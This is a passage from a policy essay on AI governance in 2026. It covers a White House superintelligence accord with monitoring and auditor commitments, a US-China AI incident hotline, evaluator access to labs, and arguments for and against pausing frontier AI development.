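METR's measurement shows that outsiders can learn something important from inside a company. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect commercial secrets. Evaluators who see only part of a company's work might miss a training run it wanted to hide.

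Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a law on AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may not welcome any such bill.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White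 House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord sets no limit on training and doesn't require anyone to pause after a failed audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does offer some verification, since an auditor would check whether a company's controls work. But it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company could choose a lenient one.

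An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. If the government uses that term for ordinary AI, a ban on superintelligence would be even harder to write than Dean Ball thought in 2025.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported that they would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The announced steps include no inspections and no limit on training. The hotline could still help if one country's AI agents accidentally attacked the other's computers, because the responsible government could quickly explain the mistake. In his November essay, Amodei praised the hotline but still listed coordination with China as something for the United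 States to pursue.

### The old objections in new hands

Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that it could be built safely. Bill Gates, Marc Andreessen and Andrew Ng had used similar arguments in 2023 against any slowdown, but Amodei used them to limit how far a slowdown should go. He thought America's lead, protected by chip controls, left room for reasonable precautions.

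Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. The answer would show whether China was really the obstacle. If Amodei would oppose a pause even then, his case depends on his belief that companies can build AI safely, which Mowshowitz thought Amodei had asserted without explaining.

Trump's version of the objection that a pause would give up the American lead has changed little since 2023. The Chinese newspaper Global Times made the opposite complaint, accusing Amodei of trying to curb China's development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States withheld its best chips. That combination may preserve the American lead, but it gives China less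 reason to accept a limit.

Fewer people running AI companies now object that the danger has not been demonstrated. Yann LeCun and Ng still doubt that the incidents point to human extinction, but Amodei and Altman accept that current models are dangerous enough to justify slowing down. Most of the means of verification that Matheny and Geoffrey Hinton found lacking in 2023 are still missing, though Amodei treats this as a reason to put evaluators inside companies before agreeing on limits.

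Andreessen's suspicion of "bootleggers" also persists. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said Amodei's speed limit would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asked who would control the officials with the power to stop AI. A waiting period that applied only to frontier models would spare most newcomers and slow Anthropic and OpenAI first. His question about the officials is harder to answer, because an agency with the power to extend the waiting period could do so for political reasons.
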